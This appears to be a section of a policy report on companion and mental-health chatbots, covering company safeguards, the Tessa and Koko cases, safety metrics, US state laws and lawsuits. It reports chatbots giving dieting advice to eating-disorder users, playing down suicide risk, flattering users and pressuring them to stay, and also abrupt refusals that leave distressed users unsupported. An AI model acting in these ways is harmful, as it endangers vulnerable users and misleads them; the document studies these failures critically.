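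### Why people doubted that voluntary measures would be enough

Better engineering could fix many of these failures. Incentives are a deeper worry, because a safeguard that works often interrupts a conversation that makes money. When Character.AI decided to bar minors from its chats, it stood to lose about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A safeguard can also make the product worse. Alex Cardinell, who founded the companion app Nomi, said in a May 2024 interview that a companion should stay in character with a user who mentions self-harm instead of switching to "corporate-speak". The journalist Casey Newton, one of the interviewers, found this absurd. Cardinell had a point about cold, scripted replies, but his approach lets a language model decide what would help.

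Companies also have reasons to be careful, since a death can bring a lawsuit and bad publicity. But these consequences are uncertain and come later, while a drop in use shows up the same week.

The company also decides what counts as safe and whether it has succeeded. For example, Replika's team judged a safer model partly by whether users flagged fewer of its replies as "Offensive". This measure can catch insults, but someone who receives inaccurate reassurance has no reason to flag it. The team acknowledges that learning from users' upvotes can make the model agree with them too much.

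Finally, a company can withdraw a measure. Luka probably relieved some distress when it gave existing Replika users their erotic role-play back. But it had removed the feature after complaints about aggressive chatbots, so the reversal also shows how strongly paying customers can influence a safety decision. Common Sense Media gives an example from outside mental health. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate protection against catastrophic risks. The company argued that pausing alone would only help less careful competitors, and any company under competitive pressure could make the same argument against a costly safeguard for distressed users.

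### Tessa

Psychologists designed the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. Its main safeguard was that it could give only prewritten replies, because the team thought AI wasn't ready for its users. "By design it, it couldn't go off the rails," said Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew Tessa in 2023, after the chatbot had lost this safeguard.

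The company Cass ran Tessa for NEDA. In 2022, Cass added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could write replies that no clinician had seen. In March 2023, NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, and expand its use of Tessa.

In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and eat no more than 2,000 calories a day. NEDA first issued a statement dismissing her account, then deleted it when the evidence supported her, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*. NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots.

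Cass said that NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. NEDA said that nobody had told it about the change and that it would have refused. Whoever is right, no rule required clinicians to test new versions of Tessa before they reached users, and the public was using a different version from the one researchers had studied. A general filter for harmful content probably wouldn't have helped, because a limit of 2,000 calories is ordinary advice for many adults, and only someone who knew Tessa's users would have seen the danger.

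Scripted replies would not have prevented every problem. In October 2022, another eating disorders specialist complained that Tessa was telling people to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass removed the wording and said it came from the prewritten replies, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. So NEDA had a warning seven months before it withdrew Tessa, but apparently nobody then checked everything the chatbot could say. The reports don't show how many people received such advice or whether it made anyone ill.

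### Koko

In October 2022, Koko, a service on which people in distress get support from other users, let helpers draft replies with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Helpers could edit, send or reject each draft, so a person approved every message, a safeguard that most chatbots lack. About 4,000 people took part, and the test produced some 30,000 messages, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. Co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that recipients rated these messages significantly higher than messages that people wrote alone. Koko still ended the test after a few days because the exchanges felt "kind of sterile".

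Morris also wrote that the approach failed once people found out a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived its users. Morris replied that "people" meant himself and his team. He said Koko had told users about the AI when they joined, and that each message included the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". He later told Hepburn that senders and recipients had opted in.

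If that is accurate, the test was less deceptive than many people believe, but it had no independent ethics review before it began. A review board could have checked whether people understood that they were part of a test, since they could read that a bot had helped with a message without realizing this. It could also have asked what would happen if a draft was harmful. Koko did not need such approval because it was a private company working outside formal medical care.

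A board might also have questioned how closely people checked the drafts. Morris reported that response times halved, to "well under a minute". That leaves little time to read a stranger's account of a crisis, judge a draft and correct it. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Gizmodo that companies should "overly disclose" what they are doing when they test technology on vulnerable people. He added that failed experiments in this industry often go unpublished, so other companies can repeat them.

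### What companies have changed since

**OpenAI.** In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 clinicians. It also began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and widened access to crisis hotlines. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common:

| Type of conversation | Estimated drop in ordinary use | Drop found by clinicians on hard cases | Replies meeting the standard in automated tests |
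|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other columns compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so the columns don't measure the same improvement. The first two columns also give only relative changes, so a 65% drop could mean that bad replies fell from 20% to 7% of sensitive conversations, or from 2% to 0.7%.

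Even the clinicians often disagreed about which replies were acceptable. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. This partly reflects that good care is a matter of judgment, but it also gives a company considerable freedom to choose the standard that its model then meets.

Independent tests suggest that ChatGPT has improved in explicit crises but still has serious gaps. In mid-2026 it hardly ever played down a suicidal user's danger in tests by Liao and colleagues, but it did much worse on high-risk questions about older people from Xiao and colleagues. Neither team compared ChatGPT before and after the October update, and outside researchers don't appear to have tested the 65% to 80% estimate. They don't appear to have tested the claimed 80% improvement on emotional reliance either, since most outside tests concern suicide.

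Since May 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT has kept short, temporary notes about signs of serious danger and used them in later conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that safe responses across several chats improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, but it doesn't give the rates before and after. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. Users also may not know why ChatGPT has become more cautious. No outside team seems to have tested the notes.

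Anthropic publishes more of its absolute scores, including some bad ones. In late 2025, its Claude Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. The previous model, Opus 4.1, did so in 56% of the longer conversations. In another test, Anthropic had new models take over old conversations, some of which had become sycophantic. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says it trained Haiku to push back more, which users can find excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus. It therefore accepted a worse score on this test partly to make the model more pleasant to talk to.

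Common Sense Media's findings support some of Anthropic's claims. Within a single chat, Claude responded well to crises, discouraged attachment and kept directing users to real-world help even when they resisted. A September 2026 study by Nepal and colleagues seems to conflict with this, as Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the user refused once. But Common Sense Media tested older models in the consumer app, while Nepal's team tested the newer one without the app's instructions. Either difference could explain the conflict. If the change of model explains it, Common Sense Media's good results from February were out of date by September.

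Character.AI first added milder measures, such as a crisis-line link for conversations about suicide. In October 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. It limited them to two hours a day in the meantime and introduced a new system to check ages, as Fortune (2025) reported. The company said that regulators and news reports had raised questions about how such chats affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This admission is notable because most safeguards are content controls, and a lonely teenager can still come to rely on a chatbot as their only confidant when it avoids every forbidden topic.

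The ban doesn't protect adults, and it protects minors only if the age check works. No independent test of the new check appears to be available. The safeguards for people who can still chat performed poorly in the tests by Liao and colleagues. Companion apps, including Character.AI, rarely made a crisis referral even when the user described a suicide plan. A count of the chatbots' replies might miss a crisis link that the app displays separately, but such a link wouldn't excuse replies that encouraged the plan.

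As described, Replika has one of the more cautious designs. When its classifier detects self-harm, the app is supposed to stop generating text and send a reply that staff have chosen in advance, with questions about the user's safety and hotline information. Yet Replika gave a suicidal user no crisis number in Scholich's test, and its replies often played down the danger in the tests by Liao and colleagues. Either the classifier missed the users' messages or the company had changed the system. We can't tell which because the page describing the system is undated.

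The page also describes a planned "Relationship Bond" score that would reward users for treating their Replikas kindly. The team presents this as a way to encourage good behavior and train a safer model. The score could make role-taking worse for users who already feel guilty about neglecting the chatbot.

Research on young people shows the same lack of testing. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of children, teenagers and AI of all kinds, and found that for most of the risks, researchers had only proposed safeguards. Researchers had built few safeguards and evaluated even fewer, and the evaluations often measured technical accuracy instead of whether anyone was safer.

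### Speed and outside pressure

Companies can change a chatbot much faster than a legislature can pass a law. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. On September 2, the company announced a 120-day plan in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) and promised parental controls within a month. It released its main update in October. Character.AI gave itself less than four weeks to end open-ended chat for minors.

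Companies can also correct a measure that turns out badly. In late September 2025, OpenAI was testing a system that moved emotional messages to a different model mid-chat. After users reacted strongly, the head of ChatGPT publicly explained how it worked (quoted in Willison, 2025). If reminders that a chatbot isn't human do prove harmful to lonely people, a company could drop them in a day, while a law requiring them would stay in force until someone amended it.

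However, both companies acted under pressure. The columnist Olson (2025) points out that OpenAI announced its age estimates hours before a congressional hearing, and argues that technology companies tend to add safeguards only after users are harmed. Character.AI cited questions from regulators. Their speed is therefore good evidence that companies can act quickly, but weaker evidence that they would do so without lawsuits or investigations. A company can also weaken a safeguard just as quickly, before outside researchers have finished testing it.

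Torous told Hepburn that mental health AI companies had not shown "great self-regulation", and that clear outside rules would let them compete on what works. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) concludes that protecting consumers will require government action. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested that the US government require safety tests before a company releases a new model.

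### When a refusal leaves someone without support

Stronger safeguards can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, describe a user who wrote of feeling "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning cut the conversation off, leaving the user distressed and isolated. Ni and Yang argue that an abrupt refusal can feel like rejection when a user most needs support, and may discourage people from seeking help again. In therapy, ending treatment suddenly without a transition counts as abandonment.

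Their paper is a viewpoint based on an anonymous online post and theories about human relationships, so it doesn't show how often this happens or how much harm it does. But the worry is reasonable, and it counts in favor of the agents in Heston's study that resumed talking after a shutdown. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. Many did so because they couldn't reach a professional or feared burdening someone they knew, and if the chat closed, they might not talk to anyone.

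Ni and Yang propose a gradual handover. The chatbot would explain its limits before a crisis arises. During a crisis, it would acknowledge the user's feelings, say plainly that a safety rule applies, and offer two to four options, such as a calming exercise or help with writing to a friend. It would also ask what makes reaching out difficult, which the chatbots studied by Nepal and colleagues rarely did. After interviewing 16 mental health experts, Ajmani and colleagues similarly argue that a chatbot should reduce the immediate danger and make the person more ready to contact someone.

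Some of the suggested wording could itself cause problems. In one line, the chatbot promises to stay "within what's safe for both of us". This implies that the chatbot is also at risk, and the wording could encourage role-taking. In another, the chatbot invites the user to come back and "keep building on what's working for you". That might comfort someone who feels rejected, but it also gives a user who is becoming dependent another reason to return to the chatbot instead of calling the friend.

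## Legal rules for chatbots that give emotional support

Some US states now require some of these safeguards by law. New York has required crisis protocols for AI companions since November 2025, and California since January 2026. According to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026. But the strictest rules protect only minors, and most of those rules take effect in 2027.

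### The wellness gap

US regulation of health products depends heavily on what companies claim their products do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may regulate an app as a medical device if the company claims it treats an illness. An app sold for general "wellness" can avoid this regulation, even if people use it in the same way. For example, if two apps give identical replies to someone with depression, the company that advertises its app as a treatment for depression may have to show that it is safe and effective, while the company that advertises its app as a way to reduce stress may not.

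This distinction works well enough for a meditation timer, which does little beyond what its label describes, but badly for a chatbot, because users decide what to talk about. Julian De Freitas and I. Glenn Cohen made this argument in a 2025 paper on AI wellness apps, which De Freitas explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?*. They worry that attachment leads to grief after updates and to emotional dependence, though they don't consider attachment itself harmful. Vague promises to "improve well-being" can also attract people who are ill, although nobody has reviewed the app for their use.

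When De Freitas's team tested how apps respond to crises, at least one app offered a mental health resource if a message contained the word "suicide". The app was not set up to handle "I want to cut myself". A company could sell such an app as a wellness product without showing a regulator how it responds to either kind of message.

De Freitas and Cohen want regulators to require these companies to explain how they prepare for rare but serious situations and for the risks of attachment, and to justify making a chatbot humanlike. De Freitas also suggests that companies test updates on less invested users first, such as those on free versions. That could limit the damage from a bad update, but payment is a poor measure of attachment. Some of the Replika users who felt they had lost a friend in late 2020 couldn't afford the subscription.

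The American Psychological Association raised similar concerns in a December 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about chatbots that lacked FDA clearance. It objected that nobody required these products to have evidence of "their efficacy or safety" (quoted in Harris, 2025). It also pointed out that HIPAA, the US law that protects medical privacy, does not cover them.

The American Psychological Association followed this in November 2025 with its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots*, which covers both general-purpose chatbots and wellness apps. The advisory attributes their popularity partly to loneliness, a shortage of providers and an insurance system that leaves many people without affordable care. The association warned people not to substitute a generic chatbot for a qualified professional, according to the University of Minnesota's *APA Health Advisory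 Warns Against Generative AI Chatbots for Mental Health Care*. This is sound advice for people who can see a professional, but many users can't, according to the advisory.

General-purpose chatbots fit the old categories even less well than wellness apps do, because their makers might not promise any improvement in wellbeing. In *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, Refoua, Gigi and colleagues (2026) argue that rules written for clinical devices and purpose-built health apps don't cover the chatbots that most people use for support. They want a framework that explicitly covers these systems and makes clear who is liable for harm.

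### State laws in force in December 2026

Three state laws deal with the gap in different ways: New York's companion law (*New York Senate Bill S3008C*, 2025), California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*.

| | New York | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 2025 |
| Covers | AI designed to simulate a lasting human relationship | Chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs | Anyone offering therapy to the public |
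| Crisis duty | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service | Maintain and publish a protocol that includes crisis referrals | None |
| Reminders that it is a machine | For everyone, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | For anyone who could mistake it for a person; every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break | None |
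| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | State regulator; up to $10,000 per violation |

New York's law probably covers Replika but may not cover ChatGPT. The law defines an AI companion as a system that remembers past conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is one of these, and if it succeeded, the law would have a gap like the one for wellness products.

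California's SB 243 defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do, and it exempts a work tool only if people use it for nothing else. The law plausibly applies to ChatGPT, which can hold a long personal conversation and remember it. Basing the rule on how people use a product seems better than basing it on how the company describes it.

The crisis duties are fairly weak. California requires a protocol but doesn't specify how often it has to work, and a classifier that misses indirect signs of danger could still meet New York's "reasonable efforts" standard. Replika and Character.AI still rarely made crisis referrals in the mid-2026 tests, when both laws had been in force for months. The simulated users lived in Singapore, so the tests don't show that either company broke US law, but they suggest that the companies had not extended the protections required by these laws to all users.

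New York also requires the reminders for lonely adults, although Laestadius and Campos-Castillo have argued that reminders may hurt some of them. The notice at the start will probably matter more than the reminders every three hours. Participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged about five minutes of use a day, so few would have seen a three-hour reminder.

From July 2027, companies must report to California each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. The state will publish the data, but the count will be hard to interpret. A company could report few referrals because few of its users are suicidal or because its software misses most of those who are. A count of missed cases would be more useful but much harder to produce, and the law doesn't require one.

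Illinois regulates the use of AI for therapy rather than companionship. Nobody may offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions. The ban exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

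The Illinois law protects people from untested products marketed as therapists, but it may also perversely favor some untested chatbots over tested ones. A company that tested a therapy chatbot in a randomized trial could not offer it as therapy in Illinois without a licensed professional conducting the treatment. A general-purpose chatbot with no such evidence may be able to stay on the market because its maker never mentions therapy. The law does not make clear whether a chatbot counts as "self-help materials", so a regulator or court may have to decide.

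Tennessee has a narrower rule, in effect since July 1, 2026, that prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). It targets the deception more directly, without ruling out therapy chatbots that are identified as software.

### State laws that start in 2027

California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. Lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents sued OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI supported it, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports. The act, passed by the California Legislature (2026), uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. From July 1, 2027, a company that lets minors use one will have to:

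- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed version, and reduce those it finds
- limit minors by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, with notifications off and memory restricted
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, flattering excessively, discouraging breaks or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support
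- avoid using what a child confides to target advertising, although ads related to interests expressed in the current session remain legal.

Only a parent can change the default limits. When a danger of self-harm is credible and imminent, the law lets the company either notify a parent with a linked account or connect the child directly to a crisis line. This is more flexible than Lecher's account, which says companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. If the company knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. This flexibility seems sensible, because some teenagers will stop confiding if every disclosure reaches their parents, and some are in danger from a parent.

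Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can also sue over actual harm, but emotional harm has to amount to serious distress.

The act also requires independent audits, the first by January 2029 for chatbots already on the market. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million, probably including most makers of companion apps, are exempt until 2032. Replika and the Character.AI characters did much worse than most general-purpose chatbots in the 2026 crisis tests, so the exemption may cover the products that most need an audit.

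Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, and the text gives no later date for the deletion. Read literally, the law ends the requirement for break reminders for minors in January 2027, six months before the new protections begin. Companies may well keep the reminders even though California would no longer require them, because other states' laws will by then.

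New York has gone further in restricting how a chatbot can talk to minors. On October 28, 2026, its governor signed a ban on twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data. The ban covers nearly any chatbot that generates adaptive replies, including general-purpose ones. Among other things, the chatbot may not:

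- suggest that it is human or has emotions
- imply a personal or professional relationship with the user
- give personal opinions, make emotional appeals or flatter the user
- ask unsolicited questions about the user's feelings
- use personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before.

Companies can offer these features only to users whose age they have checked, so an adult who declines an age check will get the restricted version too.

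New York's restriction on using old information could make children less safe. If a 15-year-old mentions a suicide plan to ChatGPT on Monday, the chatbot seems to break the rule if it uses a temporary safety note about the plan on Wednesday. California's law avoids this problem because its limits on memory exempt information needed for a child's safety.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, called several of New York's categories broadly worded or undefined. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), she asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, "That was a good question" might count as flattery. The attorney general can issue rules to clarify this, but the law takes effect only about two months after its signing.

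Oregon and Washington also have companion chatbot laws that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* explains that Oregon will require companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, while Washington will require hourly reminders for minors and a protocol for eating disorders. Washington's protocol addresses the kind of danger that Tessa's upgrade exposed in 2023. Orrick reports that people in Oregon will be able to sue for $1,000 per violation.

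### Federal and European regulators

No federal agency has closed the wellness gap. On November 6, 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed mental health devices that use generative AI. In slides for the FDA, the American Psychiatric Association (2025) urged a clear line between wellness and medical treatment, and said that people were misusing chatbots as therapy and coming to harm. The committee can only recommend rules, and because the meeting was about medical devices, it didn't directly address chatbots whose makers claim no medical purpose. In May 2026, Refoua and colleagues still described the use of general-purpose chatbots for support as largely unregulated.

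The FTC can act without deciding whether a chatbot is a medical device, because its powers over unfair and deceptive practices cover almost any consumer product. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into several AI companies over possible risks to children (The Answer Detroit, *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*). An inquiry collects information and does not establish that any company broke the law. In July 2026, following its 2023 warning, the FTC published a proposed policy statement on deceptive steering.

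Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika in February 2023, before any of these state laws existed. Data protection law already gave it grounds to intervene without a law about companionship. Its order was about privacy and minors, but the response from Luka, Replika's developer, hurt adults who were attached to the app.

The European Union's AI Act addresses manipulation more directly. De Freitas and Cohen suggest that some companion apps' practices may fall under its provisions on subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that exploit vulnerable people. A message such as "I need you" to a user the app has identified as lonely seems a plausible example. Their suggestion is a legal argument, not a ruling against any app.

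### Lawsuits

In the best-known case, the Raine family sued OpenAI, alleging that Adam died by suicide because of his interactions with ChatGPT (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the sponsors of Adam's Law, goes further and states as fact that he died "after coaching by ChatGPT". Chat records can show what the chatbot wrote, but not whether Adam would have lived without it. The same is true of the 2023 Belgian case.

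Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits over their chatbots in early 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. These settlements are weak evidence about whether the chatbots caused harm, because no court decided who was right. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or only to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

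Governments have also begun to sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and British Columbia did so in September, by which time private plaintiffs had filed many suits of their own. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a case. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that:

- OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, so that users would trust it and stay longer
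- ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others
- OpenAI misled consumers about these risks.

The eight states suing OpenAI want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties. OpenAI replied that it had added parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and would keep strengthening them. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

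These suits rely on consumer protection law. It may therefore be easier to prove that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety than to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death or delusion, because the first claim depends mainly on what the company knew and what it told the public.

The claim about design is harder to prove, because agreeable replies alone don't show what OpenAI intended. Even if the states lose, the lawsuits could uncover internal records that help show its intent.

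### What the rules cover and what remains voluntary

The four concerns from 2023 now have quite different levels of legal protection:

| Concern | Rules in force in December 2026 | Added in 2027, mostly for minors | Still voluntary for adults in most places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Reminders in New York and California | Time limits; bans on simulated romance and on encouraging reliance | Limits on use; care when changing or closing a companion |
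| Manipulation | General laws against unfair and deceptive practices | Bans on emotional appeals, on discouraging breaks and on purchases "to maintain the relationship" | Letting users leave without pressure, unless a general law applies |
| Inaccurate reassurance | Crisis referrals in New York and California | Limits on flattery; more detailed crisis protocols | Judging danger correctly; following up when a user refuses help |
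| Reliance on voluntary measures | Published crisis protocol in California; penalties and lawsuits | Annual reports, risk assessments and later audits | Independent testing; sharing data on harm |

For adults, rules that address inaccurate reassurance are more widespread than rules for the other safety concerns, but they mostly cover referral to crisis services. A chatbot could show a crisis number and still tell the user that everyone feels this way sometimes. None of the three state laws in force requires a chatbot to recognize that an older person putting their affairs in order may be suicidal, or to ask why someone doesn't want to call a crisis line.

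Legal protection is weakest for emotional dependence among adults. Many adults enjoy these relationships and can decide how to spend their time, which is a reason to leave them alone. That argument is weaker when an app uses manipulation to work against a user's decision to stop. A rule against pressuring users to stay after they say goodbye would take nothing valuable from anyone, and Flourish's results in the farewell audit suggest that companies can comply.

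Most companies have no legal duty to plan for users' distress before they change or close a companion chatbot. This distress is one of the few harms that researchers can trace to a fairly clear cause. Requiring companies to give notice or let users temporarily keep the old version would be a modest step.

The state laws may not last. According to ABC News, President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. Federal legislation could replace the state laws with stronger or weaker rules.

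### The risk of taking support away

Strict rules could also take support away from people who have no other source of it. In one survey that Refoua and colleagues cite, 90.1% of users gave accessibility as a reason for using a chatbot for mental health, 70.4% gave low cost and 46.5% gave less stigma. Kenya has roughly 100 psychiatrists for 50 million people, so someone there who is told to see a professional may get no help at all. Refoua and colleagues still want regulation, and they worry about a two-tier system in which wealthy people see therapists and everyone else gets a chatbot.

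The objection is more serious for some rules than for others. A crisis referral adds an option without removing any, as long as the conversation can continue. Heavy liability is riskier because it may push companies toward the abrupt refusals that Ni and Yang criticize.

New York's ban on unsolicited questions about feelings could also keep chatbots from asking about signs of suicidal thoughts. If a 14-year-old asks for help with an essay and adds, "not that it matters, I won't be around", a good reply would ask what they mean. The state's companion law requires reasonable efforts to address suicidal thoughts, so that question is probably legal when the danger is this clear. But a cautious company might train its chatbot to avoid the subject when the hint is fainter, and chatbots already handle faint hints worst.

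The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* makes a related argument about New York's law, objecting that an earlier version would have covered tutoring, language-learning and accessibility tools that pose none of the dangers of a companion. The council represents businesses that would bear the cost, but the final definition is still broad enough to include a tutoring chatbot. Students would lose little if such a chatbot couldn't flatter them, but the ban on using health information from earlier sessions also seems to stop it from using what it remembers about a student's dyslexia, which could be a real loss.

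Researchers could test the objection, because the laws start on different dates and many states have none. They could measure how often teenagers seek help from chatbots, crisis lines, clinicians and friends before and after January 2027, and compare New York with a state that has no such law. The ban will look much better if teenagers in New York turn to people instead of chatbots than if they stop asking for help.
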